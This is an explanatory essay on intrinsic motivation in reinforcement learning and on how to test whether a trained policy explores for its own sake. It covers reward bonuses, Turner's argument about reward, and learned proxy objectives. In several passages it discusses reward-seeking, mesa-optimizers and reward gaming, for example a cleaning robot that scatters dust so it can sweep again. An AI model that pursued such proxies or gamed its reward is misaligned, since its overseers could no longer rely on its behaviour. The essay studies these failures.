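# Intrinsic motivation in learned expert policies and how to test for it

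## Intrinsic and extrinsic reward in reinforcement learning

Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its own sake. A child who takes a clock apart to see how it works is intrinsically motivated. If the child does it to earn a promised coin, the motivation is extrinsic, because the goal is a separate outcome. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues trace the term to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who had watched rhesus monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward.

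Computer scientists later took the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. They add a bonus to the score when, for example, the program reaches an unfamiliar situation or improves its predictions, and the program then explores places it would otherwise never have reached. In this usage, "intrinsic" describes a training signal. The word's meaning is much less clear for an expert policy, a program that has finished training and performs its task at a high level. If such a program still opens every door it passes, it may have come to value exploration itself, or it may explore only because doing so tends to raise the score, and the behaviour can look the same either way.

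### States, actions and return

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) describes the basic setting as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a component called the critic sends the agent a numerical reward. The *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward.

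The agent's objective is the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return; at $\gamma = 0.9$, it adds almost nothing. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

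Reward and value often differ. A corridor that leads to a treasure gives no reward, but it has high value because it leads to the treasure. Exploration can have value in the same way. An agent may gain a great deal by looking around, even if the game's reward function has no term for it.

An agent has to find some reward before it can learn what leads to it. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and scores only by picking up an object, such as a key or torch, or reaching an exit. Simple exploration methods make the agent occasionally take a random action. These actions almost never produce the long, specific sequence of moves that earns the first points, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

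The common remedy is a bonus. The designer trains the agent on

$$r = r_{ext} + \beta \, r_{int}$$

where the extrinsic reward $r_{ext}$ is the reward for the task, such as the game score, and the intrinsic reward $r_{int}$ is a quantity that the program computes without reference to the task. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. Aubret and colleagues put a separate weight on each term, which comes to the same thing as long as the task reward has some weight, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. Some researchers drop the task reward altogether and train on $r_{int}$ alone.

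Once the designer has added the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, the learning algorithm receives only their sum. Barto starts his account from the idea that the same learning process serves both kinds of reward and only the mechanism that generates the signal differs. This is convenient for engineers, but it also means that the weight updates do not record which term an action's reward came from, and an intrinsic bonus that never fades can affect the finished policy.

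### Doing something for its own sake

Most of this literature cites the definition that the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci gave in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000). A person is intrinsically motivated when they do an activity for the satisfaction of the activity itself rather than for "some separable consequence", and extrinsically motivated when they do it to reach such a consequence.

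Two students may do the same mathematics homework, one because she finds it interesting and the other because he wants a good grade. Aubret and colleagues adapt this example from Ryan and Deci, whose version contrasts curiosity with wanting the approval of a teacher or parent. The two students may work equally hard and hand in identical pages, but their reasons differ. Ryan and Deci state explicitly that motivation varies in kind as well as in amount.

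Since the homework itself does not reveal the reason, psychologists need another measure. Experimenters have most often used the "free choice" period. Participants work on a puzzle, some for a reward and some without. The experimenter then tells them they no longer have to work on it, and leaves them alone in a room with the puzzle and various other things to do. The more time a participant then spends on the puzzle, the more intrinsic motivation the experimenter infers. As Ryan and Deci state, this inference assumes that no extrinsic reason to do the task remains. The assumption does not hold if a participant suspects that someone is watching and wants to impress them. The main alternative is to ask people how much they enjoyed the activity.

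Two refinements matter when applying the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation to machines. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, Ryan and Deci (2020) describe introjected regulation, in which a person works to protect her self-esteem or avoid guilt. This motive is extrinsic even though no outside party gives the reward, because the work serves a further end. They also hold that most intentional behaviour has several motives at once. A behaviour may therefore be both intrinsically and extrinsically motivated, in proportions that someone would have to measure.

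The psychological definition also includes interest and enjoyment, which the equations above do not represent. Reinforcement learning can still adopt the structural part of the definition, which distinguishes an activity valued for itself from one valued for what it leads to.

### Intrinsic does not mean internal

A reward that an agent generates itself is not necessarily intrinsic. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against confusing intrinsic with internal motives, and they use homework to show the difference. A child who works to escape punishment by his parents has an external and extrinsic motive. If he works because he has convinced himself that it will get him the job he dreams of, his motive is internal, since nobody is pressing him, but it is still extrinsic, since he does the homework for a separate outcome. If he does it for fun, his motive is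 both internal and intrinsic. An intrinsic motive for one activity can also produce an extrinsic motive for another, as when a child who loves tennis and dislikes cycling rides her bicycle to the court. Her motive for cycling is internal and extrinsic, and it exists only because she loves tennis.

Singh and colleagues observe that all of an animal's reward signals originate inside the animal. Food is an object in the world, but the brain produces the signal that makes eating rewarding, and that signal depends on how hungry the animal is. Conversely, the reward that Harlow's monkeys got from their puzzles depended partly on the puzzles. Barto draws a similar conclusion about robots. The "agent" in reinforcement learning theory is only the component that learns from reward, and its "environment" includes everything else inside the robot's casing, including the critic.

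Where a program computes a reward does not determine why the agent acts, or whether the reward is intrinsic or extrinsic. A robot's reward for a full battery is extrinsic even if the robot measures the charge and computes the reward on board, and a novelty bonus is intrinsic even if a remote server calculates it.

Oudeyer and Kaplan note that the test of "for its own sake" can be circular, and they want a better criterion. If a student does her homework for the pleasure of it, one could call the pleasure a separable outcome and the homework a means to it. Whether an outcome is separable then depends on how one has already described the motive.

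One definition of intrinsic motivation draws on the work of Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist of the 1960s. He called properties such as novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity "collative variables" because they all depend on comparing pieces of information with one another. Under this definition, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends primarily on such comparisons rather than on what the information means. A motive to seek surprising situations of any kind is therefore intrinsic, but a motive to find water is not, because it requires that certain sensor readings stand for water.

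Under this definition, an intrinsic reward does not have to encourage exploration. A reward for highly *predictable* situations qualifies because it also depends on comparing prediction with outcome. Oudeyer and Kaplan accept it as intrinsic, although it will typically not drive the agent to explore.

### Five families of intrinsic reward

The literature contains dozens of proposals, but most of those that matter for exploration belong to one of five families. Below, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and arrives in state $s'$.

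*Visit counts* give the simplest bonus. If $N(s')$ is the number of times that the agent has visited the state it has just reached, then

$$r_{int} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

In a small maze, a square pays 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a video game the exact same image hardly ever comes back, so nearly every count would stay at one. Researchers therefore use pseudo-counts, for which Aubret and colleagues give the formula. A statistical model assigns the observation a probability $\rho$ before it has trained on it and a probability $\rho'$ after it has trained on it once more, and the pseudo-count is

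$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For example, if 3 of 9 observations so far were of a certain state, then $\rho = 3/9$. One more sighting gives $\rho' = 4/10$, and the formula returns 3, the correct count. Generalisation helps by also giving a count above zero to an image that only resembles earlier ones.

*Prediction error* pays the agent for being wrong about what it observes:

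$$r_{int} = \lVert f(s') - \hat{f}(s') \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ turns an observation into a list of features and $\hat{f}$ is the prediction of those features. The choice of $f$ matters because if the agent predicts raw pixels, a screen of random static stays unpredictable forever, and the agent can get stuck in front of it. The intrinsic curiosity module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this by learning $f$ from an auxiliary task in which a network receives two successive states and has to identify the action the agent took between them. Only features that the agent's actions affect help with this task, so background flicker is left out. A second network then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the bonus. Aubret and colleagues report that this was enough for exploration in the games *VizDoom* and *Super Mario Bros.*,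 but that the method still fails when the agent's own action causes the randomness, as with a button that brings up a random picture.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published in 2018, feeds each observation to a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output, without predicting the future. The second network's error is high on observations unlike those it has trained on and falls with every repetition, so it works much like a visit count. Aubret and colleagues discuss the method alongside the count-based ones. They list a mean score of 8,152 in *Montezuma's Revenge* after 490 million steps, against about 160 for the curiosity module's features after 100 million. Other teams' shorter runs of random network distillation reached 524 and 377. These figures come from papers with different set-ups, and training time may explain a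 good part of the gap.

*Information gain* measures how much the agent has learned from a step. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models $\phi$ of its environment, given its history $h$, and the reward is the distance between the distribution after the step and the distribution before it:

$$r_{int} = D_{KL}\big(p(\phi \mid h, s, a, s') \,\|\, p(\phi \mid h)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose that a lever either always opens a door or never does, and that the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. One pull shows the agent which is true, for an information gain of one bit, and further pulls add nothing. Tossing a coin that the agent already believes is fair also produces no information gain, whereas a prediction-error bonus would keep rewarding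 every toss. In theory this makes information gain the better measure of curiosity, but it takes a lot of computation. VIME estimates it with a neural network whose weights are probability distributions, but according to Aubret and colleagues, the method has been shown to work only in simple environments. A substitute that needs less computation is to train several models and reward the agent for going where they disagree.

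*Learning progress* pays for the improvement in a prediction:

$$r_{int} = E(t) - E'(t)$$

$E(t)$ is the error of a prediction, and $E'(t)$ is the error on the same situation after the predictor has learned from the outcome. The situation must be the same because error can also drop when a robot moves to something easier to predict. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a robot that compares its recent errors with its errors a moment earlier. When it turns from a leaf in the wind, which it cannot predict, to a white wall, which it can, its error drops sharply and it receives a large reward despite having learned nothing. One solution is to compute the error twice on the same data, before and after the update. Another is to sort similar situations into regions and track the average error within each region. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner,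 2007) takes this second approach in a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity.

*Empowerment* has nothing to do with learning. It measures how far the agent's actions determine what it will observe:

$$r_{int} = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n})$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and its maximum over all ways of choosing the next $n$ actions is called channel capacity. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this maximum is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. For example, an agent with four moves on a grid, looking one step ahead, can reach four different squares from open floor, so its empowerment is two bits. In a dead end, three of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it is. Only two outcomes remain and empowerment falls to one bit, so an agent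 with this reward stays out of dead ends.

### Does extrinsic reward ignore the agent's past?

To separate extrinsic from intrinsic reward, Aubret and colleagues propose that an extrinsic reward comes from a static function of the environment, which is unknown to the agent and does not depend on the agent's previous experience there. For example, the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* is worth the same number of points however often the agent has played. A novelty bonus for entering a room is intrinsic because it shrinks with each visit.

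The distinction works well for most of the five families. The table shows what happens to each bonus if the environment stays fixed and the agent keeps revisiting all of it.

| Family | Depends on past experience? | Payment after very long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Yes, through the number of visits | Falls towards zero |
| Prediction error | Yes, through the trained predictor | Falls to the level of the noise that no training removes |
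| Information gain | Yes, through the distribution over models | Falls towards zero |
| Learning progress | Yes, through the change in error | Falls towards zero |
| Empowerment, dynamics known | No | Stays the same |

Empowerment is hard to classify under the proposed distinction. If the designer gives the agent the rules by which the environment changes, the empowerment of every square on the grid can be calculated from those rules before the agent moves. It is then a static function of the environment, like the points for the key, and would count as extrinsic. Yet Oudeyer and Kaplan include empowerment among intrinsic rewards, and it satisfies their definition because it does not use the meaning of any observation. If the agent has to learn the rules first, its *estimate* of empowerment changes with experience, and the same quantity would count as intrinsic. The classification would then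 depend on how much the designer chose to reveal, which is an odd basis for a distinction between motives.

Empowerment resembles a class of rewards that Oudeyer and Kaplan call "morphological". These rewards compare signals that arrive at about the same time and need no memory of what the agent has learned. One example is a reward for moments when many sensors vary together. Oudeyer and Kaplan note that such rewards typically produce a fixed motivation.

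A further difficulty is that whether a reward depends on the agent's past depends on what the state includes. If the table of visit counts is added to the state, the count bonus becomes a fixed function of the enlarged state. This addition is reasonable, because Aubret and colleagues themselves adopt a framework in which the state includes the agent's internal context. Hunger raises a related problem. It depends on what the agent has recently eaten, and so on its history, but they class it as an internal and extrinsic motivation.

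Dependence on experience is a useful sign that a reward is intrinsic. Four of the five families show it, and it explains why such bonuses tend to fade as training goes on. But defining intrinsic reward this way would exclude empowerment, which most researchers count as intrinsic. A simpler definition that includes empowerment is that a reward is intrinsic if the program computes it without reference to the task. Whether a reward is intrinsic then depends on the task, so anyone using this definition has to specify what the task is.

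### Rewards that come out of selection

Singh and colleagues press on exactly this spot. They ask where an agent's reward function comes from in the first place, and for animals the answer is evolution. Their framework has two levels. At the outer level stands a fitness function $F$, which assigns a number to the whole life history $h$ of an agent. At the inner level an agent spends its life learning from some reward function $r$. The optimal reward function is the one that makes the learning agent fittest, on average, across a range of environments:

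$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{env}\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

Nothing here requires $r^*$ to resemble $F$, and in their experiments it did not.

The first experiment used a grid of 6 by 6 squares with two boxes in the corners. To eat, the agent had to find a closed box, open it, and take the food on the very next step, before it escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. The experiment tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The best reward function gave the highest reward for having eaten. But it also gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open, compared with −0.05 in all other hungry states, so opening a box was rewarded even if it was empty. Agents with this reward function opened boxes throughout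 the half of their lives without food, and already knew how to get the food when it appeared. With the best reward function that depended only on eating, agents mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

In the second experiment, an agent foraged in three short corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent planned with a model that wrongly treated the current observation as the full state of the world. The reward could combine two terms, one for eating and one for taking actions the agent had not recently taken in the same place. The results below are averages over 200 sampled environments, with agent lifetimes of 10,000 steps.

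| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The reward function that led to the most worms being eaten gave most of its weight to something other than eating worms.

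These results have limits. The researchers chose the features from which the search could build a reward, and they included the recency term because they expected it to help. The experiments therefore show that such a reward can perform best when it is among the options, but not that evolution would produce it. The advantage also depends on the agent's weaknesses. Singh and colleagues say that an agent with unlimited time and an adequate learning method could do without the extra terms in a stable environment, and that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for what the agent lacks.

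The foraging experiment still considerably weakens any sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Both reward terms are there because agents with them ate more worms, though eating contributes to fitness more directly than exploring does. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree, by how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. They add that, strictly speaking, even eating and sex are only predictors of that success, so every built-in reward could be called intrinsic.

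Singh and colleagues treat the reward for exploration as primary, which means that evolution built it in from the start. Clark Hull's drive theory, an older theory in psychology, held that animals find exploration rewarding because they have learned, in their own lifetimes, that it leads to food or safety. A reward learned this way is a secondary reward, and the value function plays that role in reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against Hull's explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had the chance to learn any such connection. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating. A secondary reward also stops being rewarding unless the animal occasionally encounters it together with the primary one, while the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without this pairing.

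So two explanations of the same behaviour can both be true. The search kept the recency term because it led the agent to worms, but the agent received that reward for every action it had not taken recently, whether or not there was a worm at the end of the corridor.

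## What it would mean for a trained policy to be intrinsically motivated

The foraging agent of Singh and colleagues kept its reward function while it foraged and continued to learn from it. With most trained policies, the designer instead freezes the weights when training ends and switches off the code that computed the reward, including any bonus for novelty. The network then only receives observations and returns action probabilities. If such a policy is intrinsically motivated, the motive must lie in how its frozen weights turn observations into actions.

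Training a policy with a bonus does not guarantee that the finished policy values what the bonus rewarded. The bonus may have shrunk to almost nothing by the end of training, and later updates for the game score may have erased its effects. Conversely, experimenters have found exploratory behaviour in policies that they never rewarded for exploring. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw a general distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for, if anything. They point out that once training is over, an agent's actions no longer depend on the objective that the learning algorithm used.

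### Reward as a cause of the policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes a network's weights and need not be anything the network pursues. He has in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In the simplest of them, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

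The gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable in that state, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The return $G_t$ determines how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less probable. The network does not receive $G_t$ as an input.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and those dealt with rubbish and bins. Nothing in the update requires the network to represent the button, let alone value it. Turner adds that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He also gives the example of evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things.

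The main objection is that reward and task almost always differ somewhere in training. A human rater may prefer flattery to a correct answer, and a software test may contain an error. In these cases, a policy that predicts what will earn reward does better than one that just does the task. Gradient descent moves towards policies that earn more, so there is good reason to expect it to find the reward-predicting one. Defenders of Turner's argument answer that the advantage matters only in cases the agent meets during training, and that an agent that never tries the unintended route gets no update towards it. This answer works well for a game with a clean score, but it gets weaker as small gaps between reward and task become common. In December 2025, Turner partly accepted the objection for language models, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins and training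 could strengthen the reasoning about reward that is already there.

Turner's conclusion seems the safer default for a game-playing network whose observations contain no information about how its reward is computed. It also applies to extrinsic reward, so a policy trained on the game score need not value the score. Ruling out a taste for novelty therefore doesn't show that the policy explores for the sake of points.

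In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes this tension as a puzzle about reward in natural agents. Reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that drives learning and something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. Turner in effect keeps the first role and drops the second.

### What a policy without memory can seek

A frozen policy without memory computes its action probabilities from the current observation alone. It gets the same input on its first visit to a room as on its hundredth, so it gives the same probabilities, though the actions it samples from them may differ. Whether a state is novel depends on what the agent has seen before, and the policy's input does not include the visit count $N(s)$. The policy therefore cannot seek novelty as such, whatever bonus was used to train it.

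A policy without memory can still seek out what it hasn't tried if the environment shows what it has already done. For example, if opened doors stay open on the screen, the policy can head for the closed ones.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) explain in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* that the missing counts already cause trouble during training. The same step earns different bonuses at different times, and the agent cannot observe the reason. They compare this with an environment that gives different rewards on odd and even steps. The best policy there alternates, but a policy that cannot tell odd steps from even ones cannot do this. Bonuses from prediction networks, such as random network distillation, have the same problem because the predictor's weights keep changing. Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose adding the counts, or a summary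 of them, to the observation. A policy trained this way can respond directly to novelty as long as it keeps receiving the counts.

How much memory matters also depends on whether we look at one run or many. For example, an agent might stand between two dead-end corridors with time for two trips. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin before each trip. Over many runs it visits both corridors equally often, but in half of the runs it walks down the same corridor twice. An agent that remembers its first trip can visit both corridors in every run. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proves a more general result for agents that try to spread their visits as evenly as possible. Within a single run, policies that use the history can do as well as any policy, while memoryless policies generally do worse. The paper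 also proves that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known.

A policy's memory limits the kinds of novelty it can seek. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018) tested two novelty bonuses on agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. One bonus was $\beta \, n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ counts sightings of an observation since training began, so it shrank towards zero with repeated sightings. The other gave $\beta$ the first time an observation appeared in each episode. If a frozen policy's memory resets at the start of every episode, the policy can seek what is new in the current episode but not what it has rarely seen over its whole history, because it keeps no count across episodes.

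A memoryless policy can still favour *kinds* of state that used to be novel. If distant rooms earned large bonuses late in training, the policy may keep heading for them however familiar they have become. It can also favour states that give it more control. Empowerment, which measures that control, does not depend on past visits on a fixed grid, so a network can learn to recognise it from the current observation. A memoryless policy that avoids dead ends may therefore be pursuing exactly what an empowerment bonus rewarded. A policy trained on visit counts cannot do the same without memory unless the environment shows where it has been.

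### Four explanations of the same behaviour

A policy trained in mazes where doors sometimes hid treasure might open every closed door it passes. It may have a *habit left by a bonus*, meaning that opening doors earned a novelty bonus in training and the updates strengthened the response, so that a closed door now triggers it. Or it may open doors as a *means to extrinsic reward*, because treasure may lie behind them. In that case, whether it opens a door depends on what it can infer about treasure.

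The policy may instead have novelty, information or control as a *terminal value*, meaning that it seeks new rooms, knowledge of the maze or a wider choice of moves whether or not they lead to anything else. The last explanation is *pursuit of the reward signal*, also called reward-seeking, in which the policy opens doors because it predicts that the reward process will reward doing so. This is hard to believe of a small maze network, which has had no reason to learn to represent a reward process, but researchers have begun to measure it in language models.

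Novelty, information and control are different ends, though people use "curiosity" loosely for all three. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent must first choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play gives no report but keeps the display active, showing random digits, as well as colours that respond to the buttons by a known rule. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, but without inspection, no finite period of silence can prove that the alarm will never ring.

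A count bonus summed over 64 or more steps is highest for policies that skip inspection, because the active display produces more varied observations. Two bonuses for surprising observations also favour skipping inspection, since the display stays random even when there is nothing left to learn about it. Empowerment favours skipping it too, because the buttons keep working on the digits. By contrast, Viteri and colleagues show that undiscounted total information gain always favours the better-informed policy when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. These are proofs about ideal policies, mostly in one purpose-built environment, and they do not show how trained networks behave. They do mean that "this policy is curious" is too vague to test unless one specifies what the policy is supposed to be curious about.

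Four changes to the maze help to separate the explanations. The first makes novelty useless by putting the goal in plain view and ensuring that new rooms never help to reach it. The second moves the goal, as researchers did with the coin in the platform game CoinRun. The third tests the agent when no later payoff is possible, either on the final step or once it has collected everything. The fourth adds repeated exposure, with many passes through the same rooms within one episode. The table assumes that the policy can recognise these conditions and, where necessary, remember what it has seen.

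| Explanation | Novelty is useless | The goal moves | No later payoff is possible | After repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit left by a bonus | Keeps opening doors that look like those in training | Repeats its old responses | Keeps opening doors | No decline |
| Means to extrinsic reward | Stops | Searches until it finds the goal | Stops | Stops once it knows what it needs |
| Novelty or information as a terminal value | Continues, even at some cost | Explores the changed area, and may continue after finding the goal | Continues | Turns to what is less familiar |
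| Control as a terminal value | Prefers places with more options, new or old | Same preference, wherever the goal is | Same preference, if its actions still have effects | No decline |
| Pursuit of the reward signal | Continues only if it expects payment for exploring | Goes where it expects payment | Stops, unless exploring itself earns payment | Declines only if it expects the payment to fade |

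The third column gives the clearest contrast between exploring as a means and exploring as an end, but it can still mislead. A policy with no information about the time remaining cannot identify the final step, so it may open a door as a means to treasure even when there is no time left to collect it. Useless novelty can mislead in a similar way, because a policy that explores as a means will not stop until it has some evidence that the new rooms are empty.

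A habit and a terminal value would both lead a policy to keep exploring, and one way to distinguish them is to change how the policy can get information. Suppose a maze has windows instead of doors, and looking through one shows what is in the next room. A policy that values information should use the windows if it can work out what they do, but a habit triggered by closed doors gives it no particular reason to. Mixed cases are also likely, as they are in people. A network could well combine a door-opening habit with a competent search for treasure.

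### How a means could become an end

Exploration usually starts out useful, but a policy could come to value it in itself. We can begin to see how by looking at policies that plan. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. The learning algorithm selects this objective only indirectly, by keeping what produces good results in training, so the network may end up with a proxy that was correlated with reward there. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.

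A proxy can also save computation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that stubbing it slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Similarly, an agent could calculate in every new maze whether looking around is likely to lead to treasure. If looking around nearly always led to treasure in training, an agent that just values unseen rooms would score as well with less computation. Checking whether exploring was still worthwhile would have made hardly any difference to the reward, so training would have put little pressure on the network to develop or keep a part that did this.

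The argument holds only if the link between the proxy and the reward is stable. If exploring wasted time in half of the training mazes, a policy that first checked whether exploring would help would get more reward, and training would favour that check. So exploration is more likely to become an end in itself if it always increased reward during training than if it did so only sometimes.

Training may fail to separate a means from an end even when the data show which one is rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with reward only for the light. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects on behaviour, and an agent that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises light. Entering a new room and then finding treasure there has the same structure. This argument remains theoretical.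 Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy, and they admit that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers are poorly understood.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, put the confusion into mathematical form. Let $r$ be the true reward, which expresses what a person wants as an end, and let $V_*$ be the optimal value function, which is also high in states that are merely useful. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, up to shifting and rescaling,

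$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta \, V_*$$

Here $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1, and has nothing to do with the weight on a bonus.

Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. A successful attempt takes the agent to an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

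With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If $\beta = 0.05$ and the common state counts as zero, the proxy reward for the intermediate state is about 3.9 instead of −1. An agent that maximises the proxy stays in that state, because it collects 3.9 per step there and full rounds would bring only about 1.02. It never goes on to the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, a degree of conflation just above 0.02 is enough to cause this behaviour.

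Something similar happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues cite. Researchers trained agents on reward functions learned from human feedback. The learned function gave a high reward for climbing a ladder on the way to the key, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Not every environment is this sensitive. Their example depends on a goal that the agent can rarely revisit and a useful intermediate state where it can stay for any length of time.

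Marklund and colleagues study reward functions, so applying their work to a policy's own values is an extrapolation. Still, many algorithms train an estimate of the value function alongside the policy and reinforce steps that raise the estimate, even before any reward arrives. A policy trained this way is reinforced immediately for reaching useful states, and could plausibly come to pursue them regardless of what made them useful.

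An animal's secondary rewards fade when the primary reward stops accompanying them, but a policy with frozen weights cannot unlearn the connection this way. If new rooms stop leading to treasure, the policy may keep entering them indefinitely unless it can adapt using its memory of the episode. Its persistence might mean that it values new rooms, or only that it still acts on an outdated estimate of where they lead.

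### Does talk of motives add anything?

A sceptic could object that a policy is just a function from situations to action probabilities. Anyone who knows the function knows everything the policy will do, so a motive seems to add nothing. Motives are also too easy to attribute. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a *behavioural objective*, the objective that its behaviour appears to optimise. One can always construct an objective that a thing satisfies perfectly by assigning 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else.

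That objective is useless because writing it down requires already knowing the behaviour. A motive is informative when it is much shorter than a list of actions and still predicts what the policy will do in situations nobody has recorded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "It goes to doors" and "it goes to red things" fit every training run equally well, but they predict different destinations in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

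The sceptic is right that a complete table of the function would settle the matter, but nobody has one for a large network. A tester has a limited set of recordings and needs to predict what the network will do outside them, where different motives would lead to different behaviour. Using the word this way does not imply that the network enjoys exploring, or that it runs an internal search, which is how Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, so a definition based on choices is the more practical place to start.

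### A working definition

A policy is intrinsically motivated towards X to the degree that it gives up extrinsic reward to pursue X when X cannot lead to extrinsic reward later, and does so in unfamiliar settings.

If a policy is intrinsically motivated to seek X, X has to be something specific, such as rooms the agent has not entered in this episode, information about where the walls are, or squares with more available moves. A memoryless policy cannot seek rooms it has not entered unless its observation shows which ones they are.

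We can measure how strongly a policy is intrinsically motivated by how much extrinsic reward it gives up. Suppose that it will sacrifice up to 3 points to enter an unseen room, but also up to 1 point to enter an equally distant room that it has already seen. Part of the sacrifice is then due to clumsiness or a general tendency to wander, and only about 2 points can be attributed to novelty. A policy that explores only when it loses no reward by doing so scores zero, although it may have a preference for novelty that is too weak to outweigh any loss of reward.

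The requirement that X cannot bring any later benefit is meant to rule out exploration as a means to something else. It does so only if the policy can detect that no benefit will come, so the tester has to check this separately, for example by seeing whether the policy stops other kinds of preparation near the end of an episode. Reward-seeking needs its own check, because a policy that expects a bonus for entering new rooms would also give up points to enter them. If its choices change when it has reason to expect a different reward, it is pursuing the reward rather than the rooms.

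Testing a policy in an unfamiliar setting helps rule out habit as the explanation for its behaviour. The setting should differ from training in the cues that could trigger an old response, while still letting the policy recognise X and reach it. Rearranging the doors of a familiar maze is a weak test, because the doors could still trigger the old response. A stronger test is a maze where the policy can see a new room only by pulling a lever, provided that it has had a chance to find out what the lever does.

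## Checking how exploration got into the policy

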